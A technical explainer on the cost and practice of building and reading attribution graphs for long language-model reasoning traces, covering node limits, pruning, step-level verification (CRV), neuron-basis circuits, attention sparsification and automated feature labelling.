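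Neuronpedia, a website for exploring dictionary features, runs the library for anyone who enters a prompt. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, announced that users would get a graph for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 "a few seconds" after submitting a prompt. This figure comes from a newsletter rather than a benchmark, but it is broadly in line with the estimate of about a second for 20 tokens on a larger model. When the site added graphs for Qwen3-4B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, it limited prompts to 64 tokens. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, explained that memory optimisations and benchmarking were still to be done and expected to raise the limit soon. The example trace is 156 times as long as that limit, so a full graph for it would take about 24,000 times as much work as a 64-token graph.

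Published studies also use short inputs. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on only 260 short prompts because generating the graphs takes a lot of compute. Hanna and Ameisen describe their study as the largest feature-circuit study on open models, with models of up to 14 billion parameters, but their prompts are a few short sentences at most, such as one asking what to call a person who handles financial records. Yang and colleagues' graphs for a vision–language model cover somewhat longer inputs, since each image takes up 256 positions. With 48 active features per position at each of 34 layers, a full graph over the image alone could have more than 400,000 feature nodes.

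None of these groups reports how run time changes with input length. An analyst with a long trace should time a few hundred backward passes at full length before deciding to compute a graph. This test takes minutes and replaces most of the assumptions above with measurements.

### Why attention looked where it did

The attribution graph takes the attention weights as given. A head computes them from scores that compare a "query" at the current position with a "key" at every earlier position. In the two-number example above, the weight of 0.5 is part of the edge, but the graph doesn't show why it was 0.5 and not 0.05.

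Some outputs are explained mostly by why the model attended to a particular earlier token. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Small attention-only models do this with an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came after it. The head attends to "Sally" because it follows the earlier "Aunt", which matches the current word. The graph for Haiku has edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features and to the output, but nothing about "Aunt". A reader would learn only that the model wrote "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier.

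The multiple-choice question about the end of World War II has the same problem, but there the researchers couldn't fill the gap by guessing. They eventually found three features that seem to fire on the correct option of multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that these features play a crucial role. Their best hypothesis is that the features mark the correct option so that attention can find it, but they stress that this involves a lot of conjecture. Finding the features took manual work on one short question, and nothing in the graph indicated that they were important.

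The omission probably matters more in longer traces, because the model has more of its own earlier results to pick from. In the base-16 example from *Thought Anchors*, the model first arrives at 20 bits and later at the correct 19. A graph for the "19" in the final answer would probably lead back to the sentence where the model worked out 19, which distinguishes copying the result from recalculating it. But the graph wouldn't show why the model passed over the 20, which an analyst studying how the model corrected itself would want to know.

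Researchers who study retrieval from context have to limit their claims when their circuits hold attention fixed. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), for example, studies how language models store and use information in a memory. Its circuits hold attention fixed, and the paper presents them as showing how a model transforms the information that attention delivers, not how attention finds it.

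Explaining an attention weight means breaking down the score that produced it. The score is a product of the query and the key, each of which is a sum of contributions from features. The score is therefore a sum over pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position. A pair might be "the current word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues warn that this causes a "quadratic explosion" in complexity.

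For the CLT in the example, about 50 features per token have fired by the middle of the model, which gives 2,500 pairs of features for each attention score. The trace has about 51 billion scores (1,024 heads times 50 million pairs of positions), so the full breakdown would have about 130 trillion entries. At 4 bytes each, they would take up 500 TB, more than 100 times the size of the edge table. The breakdown for one head at one token has 25 million entries and takes up 100 MB. An analyst can therefore explain a few important attention steps but not all of them.

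Even then, the breakdown is only part of the answer, because a head's weights add up to 1. A position can receive a high weight because its own score is high or because the other positions' scores are low. Explaining why the model used the 19 and not the 20 therefore requires comparing the scores at both positions. Ameisen and colleagues also suspect that several heads may produce one behaviour together, so looking at a single head could mislead.

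Hanna and colleagues cite *Tracing Attention Computation* by Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) as an attempt to deal with this by adding SAEs for attention or the residual stream to the method, which means training and running more dictionaries. In August 2025, the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues noted that nobody had yet reproduced an attribution method that covers attention on open models. Neuronpedia has since added a circuit tracer for Qwen3-1.7B that uses Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers. For each attention feature, it lists the single features and the pairs of query and key features that contributed most to where it attends. The Aunt Sally graph lacks this kind of explanation, but Qwen3-1.7B has about a fifth as many parameters as the model in that example.

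### Where the graph runs into error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use a "replacement score" to measure the share of the influence on the output that can be traced through the graph back to the tokens of the text. The rest starts at error nodes. For the five-word prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. Even on a prompt this short, nearly two thirds of the influence in the per-layer graph started at error nodes.

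Part of the CLT's advantage probably comes from its shorter paths. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, paths from the text to the output averaged 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If 20% of every node's input came from error nodes, about 60% of the influence would remain after 2.3 steps and 44% after 3.7. Per-layer transcoders are easier to train, but an analyst who chooses them needs more backward passes and gets more paths that end at error nodes.

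In the worst cases, error nodes leave almost nothing to trace. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, misspelled and in scrambled capitals, and the model refused. Refusal features were active just before the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show how the model had recognised the request. The researchers don't find this surprising, since the prompt is very unlike ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues report in the joint review that error nodes are "simply too prevalent" in many graphs and hide the important circuits.

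A longer text doesn't in itself make the paths longer. Each edge moves to a later layer, so no path in the example can have more than 32 steps between features. But the dictionary may reconstruct late positions or unusual notation badly, which would raise the share of error at every step.

Before computing the graph, the analyst can check whether most of the input comes from error nodes. One backward pass from the target logit takes a third of a second and shows how much of the logit comes directly from error nodes. A few hundred more passes, from the features with the strongest edges to the logit, show how much of those features' input comes from error nodes. If error nodes supply most of the input, the rest of the graph is unlikely to be worth computing, and it is probably better to try another target or dictionary.

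Graphs also leave out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be the reason for an output. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku recognises a name, features for known entities suppress its "can't answer" features, so the model answers. By default, the graph has no node for the suppressed features. Adding every inactive feature is infeasible, because the example dictionary has about 42 billion combinations of feature and position in the trace, nearly all of them inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features active in at least one of the two. For a reasoning trace, the original could be compared with a resampled continuation. If the model backtracks only in the resampled continuation, the features active only there are candidates to add to the original's graph,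 and each one added requires one backward pass.

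## Reducing the cost of a graph with node limits, step-level graphs and grouped positions

Most of the work of computing a full attribution graph goes into features that barely affect the target token. An analyst can avoid much of this work by running backward passes only from the most influential features. With a limit of 7,500 features, a CLT graph for the last token of the example trace takes about 40 minutes instead of 89 hours. Grouping positions, tracing the model's own neurons or shortening the text can also reduce the work. These shortcuts tend to lose weak or distant influences, and most of the evidence for them comes from short prompts. The figures for the example trace are again calculated from the constants.

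### Expanding the most influential nodes first

Hanna and Ameisen used the circuit-tracer library with a limit of 7,500 feature nodes. The library starts from the output and works backwards:

1. Take the likeliest next tokens that together hold 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, and run a backward pass from each.
2. Use the edges found so far to estimate how much each feature influences those tokens.
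3. Run backward passes from the most influential features that haven't had one yet.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the limit is reached.

The influence estimate comes from Ameisen and colleagues and includes effects that pass through other features. It takes the absolute values of the edges into each node and scales them to add up to 1. In the earlier invented example, a "say a capital city" feature received 6 from a "capital" feature, 3 from a token embedding and 1 from an error node, which become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the "say a capital city" feature supplies half of the input to the output logit, the "capital" feature has an influence of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 along this path. Its total influence is the sum over all paths. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, this sum is

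A + A² + A³ + …

where A counts paths of one step, A² counts paths of two steps, and so on.

With a fixed number of passes, the work grows linearly with the length of the text instead of quadratically. The table gives the results for the example trace with a CLT.

| Feature nodes expanded | Share of active features | GPU time | Edge table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 minutes | 4 GB |
| 4,096 | 0.4% | 22 minutes | 16 GB |
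| 7,500 | 0.75% | 40 minutes | 30 GB |
| All 1 million | 100% | 89 hours | 4 TB |

These times assume full backward passes. Skipping the parts of the model that attribution freezes would reduce 40 minutes to about 7 minutes. Per-layer transcoders take the same time for the same number of passes, but each pass returns edges from 20.5 million features, so the table for 7,500 nodes is about 610 GB. The analyst would have to keep only the strongest edges from each pass.

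Hanna and Ameisen report that, on their short prompts, a graph took from seconds for a model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for one with 14 billion. They justify the node limit by saying that the remaining nodes are unlikely to be important. That is reasonable for a sentence, but a limit of 7,500 covers a much smaller share of a long trace. Suppose the output draws equally on 100 features and each of these draws equally on 100 others, with no overlap. The search then has 10,100 features to expand within two steps of the output, so it reaches the limit before finishing the second step, and any cause further back would be missing.

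The ranking also favours features that support the output in general over those that decide between alternatives. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". Features for "accountant" carried only a small share of the influence, yet setting these planning features to zero made the model worse at choosing "an". They think much of the remaining influence passed through features that make both "a" and "an" more likely.

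An analyst can reduce this problem by starting the backward pass from the difference between two logits. For example, to explain why the model wrote 19 and not 20, the analyst subtracts the vector for "20" from the vector for "19", so features that raise both equally cancel out. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the method can start from any direction in the model's activations, including one that represents a broad behaviour such as refusing a request. One graph built from such a direction could replace many single-token graphs, but the analyst first has to find a direction that causes the behaviour.

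### Pruning the finished graph

Pruning uses the same influence scores to remove nodes and edges after the graph has been built. Ameisen and colleagues first keep the smallest set of nodes that accounts for 80% of the total influence, then recalculate the scores and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 98% of the remaining influence. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hanna and Ameisen used the same thresholds.

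Pruning saves no GPU time, because the analyst has to compute the edges before calculating the pruning scores. It mainly makes the graph easier to read. If it had the same effect on the example trace, it would cut the 7,500 nodes to about 750, which is still a lot to read.

Pruning evaluates each node separately, so it can remove a feature whose influence is spread over many tokens. Suppose a feature for the topic of the trace is active on 2,000 tokens, and each instance supplies 0.01% of the influence on the output. Together the instances supply 20%, but pruning may remove all of them because each one is negligible. This loss is more likely in a long trace than in a short prompt. Adding up a feature's influence over all its positions before pruning avoids the problem.

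### One graph for each reasoning step

Zhao and colleagues developed Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) at Meta on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. CRV builds an attribution graph for each step of written reasoning, with a node limit and pruning, and uses the graph's statistics to predict whether the step is correct.

The researchers first trained a per-layer transcoder for every MLP block, with 131,072 features per layer and 128 active per token. That is the same width as the example dictionary but twice as many active features. The procedure for each step is then:

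1. Build a graph at the step's final token, with at most 4,096 feature nodes.
2. Prune it to the nodes and edges that account for a set share of the influence, such as 80%.
3. Calculate a fixed list of statistics from the graph.
4. Give the statistics to a classifier trained on labelled steps.

The node limit is tight. With 128 active features at each of 32 layers, a single token has 4,096, so on a 200-token text the graph includes about 0.5% of the active features. The statistics fall into three groups:

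- **Size and uncertainty:** the number of active features, the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the likeliest next token and the entropy of the next-token distribution.
- **Node strength:** the mean, maximum and spread of the feature activations, the average influence of the nodes, the influence from error nodes and the number of active features at each layer.
- **Shape:** the number and weights of the edges, how densely they connect the nodes, whether a few nodes act as hubs, and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

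The tests used arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, true-or-false logic expressions, and GSM8K school mathematics problems. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, labelled the steps. For the two artificial datasets, the researchers kept only labels that a program confirmed. They also discarded every step after the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a valid calculation from a wrong number counts as correct.

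AUROC is the chance, as a percentage, that the method gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. An AUROC of 50 is no better than guessing.

| | Arithmetic | Logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled steps | 155,434 | 126,624 | 8,737 |
| Share of steps that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, best other method | 76.45 | 58.81 | 62.55 |
| AUROC, CRV | 92.47 | 75.87 | 70.17 |
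| Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors | 37.09% | 79.17% | 79.61% |

CRV beat all the other methods, which used either the output probabilities or the model's raw activations. But the last row shows that it isn't accurate enough to check reasoning reliably. In 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong, and CRV would catch 114 of them but also flag about 3,700 correct steps. On GSM8K, it would flag nearly four fifths of the correct steps.

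The signs of error also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57.04 on GSM8K, and one trained on logic scored 44.37, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three datasets raised the GSM8K score to 70.62, so one classifier can learn several kinds of error from examples of each. An analyst would need labelled steps from the same kind of task as the trace. Long traces often mix algebra, code and prose, so collecting labelled steps for each could take a lot of work.

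It is unclear how much of the signal depends on the graph's structure. Removing the shape statistics lowered the arithmetic score from 92.47 to 90.89, while removing the node-strength statistics lowered it to 88.31. The strength statistics include both influence scores, which require a graph, and activation values, which can be computed without one. Zhao and colleagues did not compare CRV with a method that used transcoder activations without a graph. Such a comparison would show whether an analyst who only wants to detect errors could skip the backward passes.

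The choice of target token affects what the graphs can explain. The logits at a step's final token predict the token after the step, so in a step such as "7 * 14 = 98", the 98 is already part of the input. The graph may partly reflect the model's reaction to a mistake it has already written. Zhao and colleagues also tried building each graph at the final token of the previous step, before the model had written the step being checked. The AUROC fell from 92.47 to 85.95 on arithmetic and from 75.87 to 68.66 on logic, but hardly changed on GSM8K (from 70.17 to 70.32). Some of the signal is therefore present before the mistake. A graph built at either position doesn't explain why the model wrote 98, because that would require a graph with 98 as its target.

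The researchers changed individual features to test whether the graphs identified causes. For the expression (7*((5+9)+7)), the model first calculated 14 correctly, then wrote 7 * 14 = 98 instead of adding 7. CRV flagged this step, whose graph contained a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. Setting that feature to zero led the model to write 14 + 7 = 21 and then the correct answer, 147. For (-(5+(4*9))), strengthening a multiplication feature instead changed the answer from −42 to the correct −41.

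These two selected cases show that a single feature can change the course of a calculation, though Zhao and colleagues call the first a proof of concept. The first case probably didn't need a full graph. A last-layer feature acts directly on the output, so one backward pass from the logits would have been enough to find it.

Zhao and colleagues say that CRV takes orders of magnitude more resources than other verification methods and that they don't intend it for practical use. Building a 4,096-node graph for each of the 290,795 steps in the three datasets would take about 1.2 billion backward passes, even though the texts are short. Zhao and colleagues also avoided reasoning models, because search and backtracking can obscure the computation behind a single step. The example trace is this kind of reasoning text, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to it.

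On the example trace, computing one 4,096-node graph for each of the 400 sentences would take about 73 H100-hours, since the average target has 5,000 tokens before it. With 7,500 nodes, it would take 133 hours, more than the 89 hours for the CLT's full edge table, which would cover every target in the trace. Node-limited graphs therefore make sense for a few dozen targets, chosen with the methods described earlier. An analyst who needs a graph for every sentence might do better to compute the full table, if 4 TB of storage is available.

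### Grouping positions into spans

A feature that is active on four tokens of a sentence normally counts as four nodes and needs four backward passes. An analyst who only wants to know which sentence an influence came from can merge the four nodes into one.

The analyst can group the sources of an edge by adding up the edges from all of a feature's positions in the sentence. The sum is exact and makes the edge table smaller, but it doesn't save any passes.

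Grouping the targets reduces the number of backward passes. The analyst starts one pass from all four positions, and it returns the sum of the edges into them. If a feature for the number 17 contributes 2, 1, 0 and 3 to the four positions, the pass returns 6. If every CLT feature in the example trace were active on four tokens of each sentence it appears in, grouping would reduce the million nodes to 250,000. The full graph would then take about 22 hours instead of 89, and its edge table would shrink from 4 TB to 250 GB. Grouping also works with a node limit. A limit of 7,500 nodes would cover 3% of the grouped nodes, compared with 0.75% of the ungrouped ones.

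Summing over a group of positions hides differences between them. If the 17 feature raises a target feature by 3 at one token and lowers it by 3 at another, the grouped edge is zero. A sentence-level node is also the same for "48 − 17" and "17 − 48", since it doesn't record the order of the tokens. The analyst can reduce this loss of detail by keeping tokens near the target separate and grouping only the more distant text.

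Grouping positions is easier to justify for prompts built from a template, where each group can have a fixed role. In sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", one group could be the subject and another the distracting noun, and a researcher could average the results over hundreds of sentences. A reasoning trace has no such template. Neighbouring tokens may play completely different roles, and no other trace has the same roles in the same places.

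### Tracing neurons instead of dictionary features

An analyst can also build the graph from the model's own MLP neurons instead of dictionary features. This removes the encoders, decoders and error nodes, because the neurons reproduce the MLP output exactly. The usual objection is that individual neurons are hard to interpret and that the graph would need too many of them.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge the second part of this objection in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as predicting "are" rather than "is" after "The parents". They scored each neuron by its effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-scoring neurons and set the rest to their average values. With about 200 neurons kept, the model retained nearly all of its preference for the correct verb. A circuit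 of SAE features had to be about the same size to achieve this.

Two choices account for most of this result. Using the neurons' activations before the MLP block mixes them together, instead of the block's output as in earlier comparisons, made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers also switched to a scoring method called RelP, which needs one backward pass, while their previous method needed ten in their setup.

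RelP needs only one pass because it continues through the MLP blocks instead of stopping at each feature, as the transcoder method does. It treats each neuron's nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier, so a neuron's score includes its indirect effects through later neurons. Where the model multiplies two computed quantities, RelP halves the gradient so that the scores in each layer still add up to the output's value. The fixed multipliers make the scores approximate, but Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

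A graph also needs edges, which take further passes from the neurons the analyst keeps. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), from the same group, report in the follow-up paper *ADAG* that the whole process took about six hours on four H100s for 10,000 addition prompts on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or about 9 GPU-seconds per prompt. On the example trace, the scoring pass would take 0.3 seconds, and the edges would take about five more minutes if 1,000 neurons were worth keeping. The model has 14,336 neurons per layer, so the trace has about 4.6 billion neuron activations, which take up 9 GB at 16 bits each.

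The number of neurons worth keeping in a long trace is uncertain. By default, *ADAG* keeps a neuron only if it supplies at least 0.5% of the target, which is the sum of the five highest logits. If the influence on a late token is spread over thousands of earlier tokens, few neurons will reach that threshold and the graph will leave out much of the explanation. Lowering the threshold keeps more neurons but requires more passes.

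The verb-agreement test is also easier than explaining a reasoning trace. The researchers chose the 200 neurons to describe a task, using 300 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, whereas a trace has no paired text to compare it with. Arora and colleagues report that their findings also hold when they replace the paired sentence with a baseline of zero, which is closer to the situation of someone analyzing a trace, but they tested this on the same short sentences.

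Neuron graphs are also harder to read, which is partly why Arora and colleagues built the *ADAG* pipeline to group and label neurons automatically. An analyst with a good dictionary for the model will probably prefer features. If the model has no such dictionary, as with most reasoning-trained models, using neurons avoids the need to train one.

### Thinning out attention

Node limits don't shrink the attention patterns, which take up 205 GB for the example trace. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note in *Stream* that the usual methods for analysing attention need terabytes of memory beyond 100,000 tokens, because the number of links between tokens grows with the square of the length. Most of these links contribute very little, so removing them could save a lot of memory.

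*Stream* estimates which links between tokens matter for each attention head. It prunes hierarchically, so it can rule out whole blocks of text without examining every pair of tokens inside them. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the length of the text.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it uses fewer attention links. The retrained models used about 0.4% of their links and predicted the next token in pretraining text about as well as the originals.

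If the example model could also work with only 0.4% of its links, about 200 million of the 51 billion would remain. Storing their positions and weights would take a little over 1 GB, which easily fits on the GPU. The backward passes would be at most twice as fast, because moving information between positions is only about half the work of a frozen pass at this length. The benefit is larger for explaining attention itself, since breaking down every attention score into pairs of features would take about 2 TB instead of 500 TB.

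Retraining has a serious drawback for an analyst who already has a trace, because a graph of the sparse model doesn't explain how the original model wrote it. The two models may reason differently even if they predict ordinary text equally well. Estimating a mask for the original model avoids retraining, but the masked model is still an approximation, because removing thousands of weak links can have a real combined effect even if each link contributes almost nothing.

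### Cutting the text

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to build the graph over less text. A full CLT graph over 500 tokens takes about 13 minutes, or 1/400 of the time for the whole trace. The analyst can do this in two ways, with quite different results.

One way to reduce the cost is to rerun the model on only the last 500 tokens. This changes every activation that depended on the missing text. The model might no longer predict the same token, or it might predict it for another reason. If the missing text contained a result that the model later copied, the model may compute it instead, and the graph will show a calculation that did not take place in the original run. At a minimum, the analyst should keep the question and the start-of-text token.

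*ADAG* gives some evidence on how much neurons depend on distant text. Arora and colleagues took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, found the passages that activated them most strongly, and measured how much of each activation came from the preceding eight tokens. These tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers, and progressively less in later ones. The passages had at most 128 tokens, so the test can't show how much a neuron's activation at token 9,000 depends on token 1,000.

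In the later layers, most of the influence came from the start-of-text token, which the researchers left out of their main analysis. They suspect its influence reflects a known tendency of attention heads to attend to the first token when there is nothing to retrieve. That influence is another reason to keep the token when shortening a text.

The other way is to run the model on the full trace, which keeps the original activations, but build the graph only over the last 500 tokens. Information in these models only moves forward, so every route between two tokens in the window stays inside it, and the edges within the window are exact. The analyst treats what attention brings in from earlier text as one extra source per token and layer, similar to an error node. This adds 16,000 nodes to the graph's 50,000 features.

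This method loses only the origin of information from outside the window. If the model uses a "17" from 6,000 tokens earlier, the graph will show that something important came from outside but not what it was. The analyst can find the tokens that supplied it by running a full-length backward pass from the feature that received it, which takes a third of a second. When most of the influence comes from outside the window, the analyst needs many such passes and might as well apply the node limit to the whole trace.

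The analyst might instead keep 20 important sentences from different parts of the trace, also about 500 tokens in total. This saves much less time if the graph must include information that travels from one chosen sentence to another through the tokens between them. Preserving these routes requires full-length passes, which take about 4.4 hours for 50,000 features. Restricting the passes to the chosen sentences brings the time back down to about 13 minutes but drops every route through the skipped text.

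## Reading and labelling the graphs

Even a pruned attribution graph is too big to understand at a glance. Someone has to work out what its features respond to, merge the ones that play the same role, follow the paths to the output and test the explanation on the model. Anthropic's researchers estimate that this takes one to two hours per graph when the method works. At that rate, reading one graph for each of the 400 sentences in the example trace would take 400 to 800 hours. Language models can label and group a graph's features for less than a dollar, but researchers have mostly tested this on one-sentence factual prompts, and a person still has to check the result.

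### What the analyst does

Ameisen and colleagues report that a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. They built an interactive viewer for exploring these graphs. Exploring a graph has four parts.

The analyst first labels each feature, using the viewer's display of passages where it is active and output tokens it makes more or less likely. Features in early layers usually respond to particular words, and features in late layers usually promote particular words, so both kinds are easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and labelling them may require looking at the features they connect to.

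The next step is to group features into supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues choose groups to suit the explanation, so features may belong together because they are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They generally want the features in a supernode to promote each other and to push later nodes in the same direction. A feature can join a group because of only one part of its meaning. In the graph for a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for law and government in Texas, but only the Texas part mattered for that prompt.

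The analyst can then follow the paths between supernodes. In the Dallas graph, one path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also has direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut.

The last step is to test the explanation on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". To find the California features, they had to build and read a second graph for a prompt about Oakland. They settled the labels and groups before running the tests, so they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the results.

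Some regularities make the graphs easier to read. Lindsey and colleagues often saw the same feature active on many neighbouring tokens, usually with similar edges at each one, so an analyst can often treat those nodes as one. In many of their pruned graphs, nodes at the final token span all layers, while earlier tokens have nodes only in the early layers. Much of the computation therefore seems to happen at the final token, after attention has moved the needed information there, and that token is a sensible place to start reading. But many of the features there have obvious roles. In an addition prompt, for example, many only mark the text as mathematical or make a number more likely as the next token.

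Analysts without access to Anthropic's viewer can do much of this on Neuronpedia. The site announced in its newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, that users could steer single nodes and whole supernodes, and that it had a new display for long prompts.

### How many hours a graph takes

Lindsey and colleagues write that the key mechanisms can emerge "to a trained eye" in under ten minutes, and that the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours. These estimates apply only when the method works, and testing the explanation can take longer. According to Anthropic's summary for lay readers, understanding the circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of tens of words. The few-hours estimate may include testing.

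These informal estimates come from the people who developed the method and are probably too low for newcomers. Lindsey and colleagues say their viewer takes some time to master.

Reading the 400 graphs for the example trace would take 400 to 800 hours, or 10 to 20 weeks of full-time work. Computing them with 4,096 nodes each takes about 73 hours on one H100, so reading them would take a person 5 to 11 times as long. The reading estimate may be too high, because graphs from the same trace share many features and the later ones should be quicker to read. It may also be too low, because it leaves out testing and because graphs over thousands of tokens may be harder to read than the short ones it is based on.

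Many of the hours would also yield no useful explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from a quarter of their prompts. If the same share held for the trace, about 100 of the 400 graphs would be worth reading, and each useful explanation would take 4 to 8 hours unless the analyst learned to give up early on the other graphs.

The simplest way to save time is to read fewer graphs. Reading the graphs for 20 well-chosen targets takes 20 to 40 hours. Skimming all 400 graphs for ten minutes each would take 67 hours, and the reader may miss anything that isn't obvious. The other ways to save time are to reuse labels and automate the grouping.

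### Writing each label once

A feature has the same encoder and decoder weights in every graph, so an analyst can label it once and reuse the label. OpenAI researchers showed in 2023 that a language model could describe neurons from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI later adapted the approach to sparse autoencoder features. In a typical pipeline, a language model receives several passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description of it.

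*Semantic Regexes* (2025), which describes features in a structured pattern language, estimates the cost of describing a set of GPT-2 dictionaries at $65 with GPT-4o mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o. The dictionaries have about 25,000 features for each of the model's 12 layers, or roughly 295,000 in total. Ordinary descriptions cost $54 to $68 with GPT-4o mini. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the EleutherAI pipeline to label 540 features with GPT-4.1, giving it 40 passages per feature. Writing the explanations cost $5 and scoring them cost $45.

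*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) uses an agent that proposes a label for a feature, writes test sentences, measures whether the feature is active on them, and revises the label after a language model criticises it. Four rounds take 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature. This costs $0.006 with GPT-4o mini, 34 times as much as writing a label in one attempt. The paper estimates that the most capable models would cost up to $0.13 per feature. The extra calls produce a record of rejected labels and can show that a feature has several unrelated meanings.

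The table applies these prices to the example dictionary.

| Method | Cost per feature | All 4.2 million features |
|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Regexes*, GPT-4o mini | $0.0002 | $920 |
| *Semantic Regexes*, GPT-4o | $0.0037 | $15,500 |
| EleutherAI pipeline, explanations by GPT-4.1 | $0.009 | $39,000 |
| EleutherAI pipeline, scoring | $0.083 | $350,000 |
| Agent with four rounds of revision, GPT-4o mini | $0.006 | $25,000 |

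Few analysts need labels for the whole dictionary. Twenty graphs of 750 nodes each contain at most 15,000 distinct features, and labelling them all would cost about $3 at the lowest rate in the table and $90 with the agent.

A new dictionary also needs example passages. Running the example dictionary over 100 million tokens takes about 2.8 H100-hours and gives around 100 examples of a feature that is active once in a million tokens. For reading a reasoning trace, examples from other reasoning traces are probably better than examples from web text, since a feature may be active in different contexts in the two.

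Label quality is harder to measure than cost. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable, though they add that even imperfect labels revealed significant structure. A high score on an automatic test also doesn't show that a feature matters to the model's computation. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that features from randomly initialised models can score about as well as features from trained ones.

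### Grouping by description

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tested whether a language model could create the supernodes from labels alone. They used per-layer transcoders for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and GPT-5 mini did all the labelling and grouping:

1. Describe each feature from five passages that activate it and the output tokens it promotes or suppresses.
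2. Group the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, leaving irrelevant ones out.
3. Assign the remaining features in batches of 50, creating a new supernode only rarely.
4. Merge equivalent supernodes, drop irrelevant ones and move misplaced features.

A heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features cost about $0.05, and one of about 585 features cost about $0.60. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of features, so 400 graphs of 750 features would cost about $300.

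Patel and colleagues compared their groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs, using two tests. In the first, a language model read a description of a supernode and had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. In the second, it had to pick, from ten passages, the five that activate a feature in the supernode.

| Grouping | Features grouped | Supernodes | Picking the feature | Picking the passages |
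|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.7 | 6.6 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 26.9 | 7.1 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all features | 207.5 | 8.3 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random | – | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The first test favours the automatic method, because that method grouped the features by the same kind of description that the test uses. The second test, which uses the text itself, showed almost no difference between the human and automatic groups. The automatic method's main advantage may be coverage, since it organised six times as many features into slightly more supernodes.

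They also ran the pipeline on 100 questions like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. It found a supernode for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them. However, the instructions to GPT-5 mini use cities and states as examples, so the method may do worse on other kinds of questions.

The instructions to leave out features for grammar and sentence structure, and to reject any "say X" group where X is a function word, could cause problems in a reasoning trace. They remove clutter from the graph for a factual question, but in a reasoning trace a model may change its approach with a word such as "But". If the target token is "But", the pipeline might discard the features that promote it.

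### Grouping by attribution profile

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues group the model's own neurons by what they do in the graph. Each neuron has an attribution profile, which measures how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely output tokens.

ADAG compares two neurons by calculating the cosine similarity of their input parts and of their output parts, setting negative values to zero and taking the harmonic mean of the two. Suppose two neurons respond to nearly the same words, with an input similarity of 0.9, but one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, giving an output similarity of −0.5. The ordinary mean would be 0.2, but ADAG sets the −0.5 to zero, so the harmonic mean is 0. ADAG averages these values over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then runs a standard clustering algorithm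 on the averages. The researchers choose the number of clusters by hand.

The harmonic mean keeps neurons with opposite effects apart. With 16 clusters on the capitals prompts, only 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 14.4% when k-means, a common clustering method, was applied directly to the profiles.

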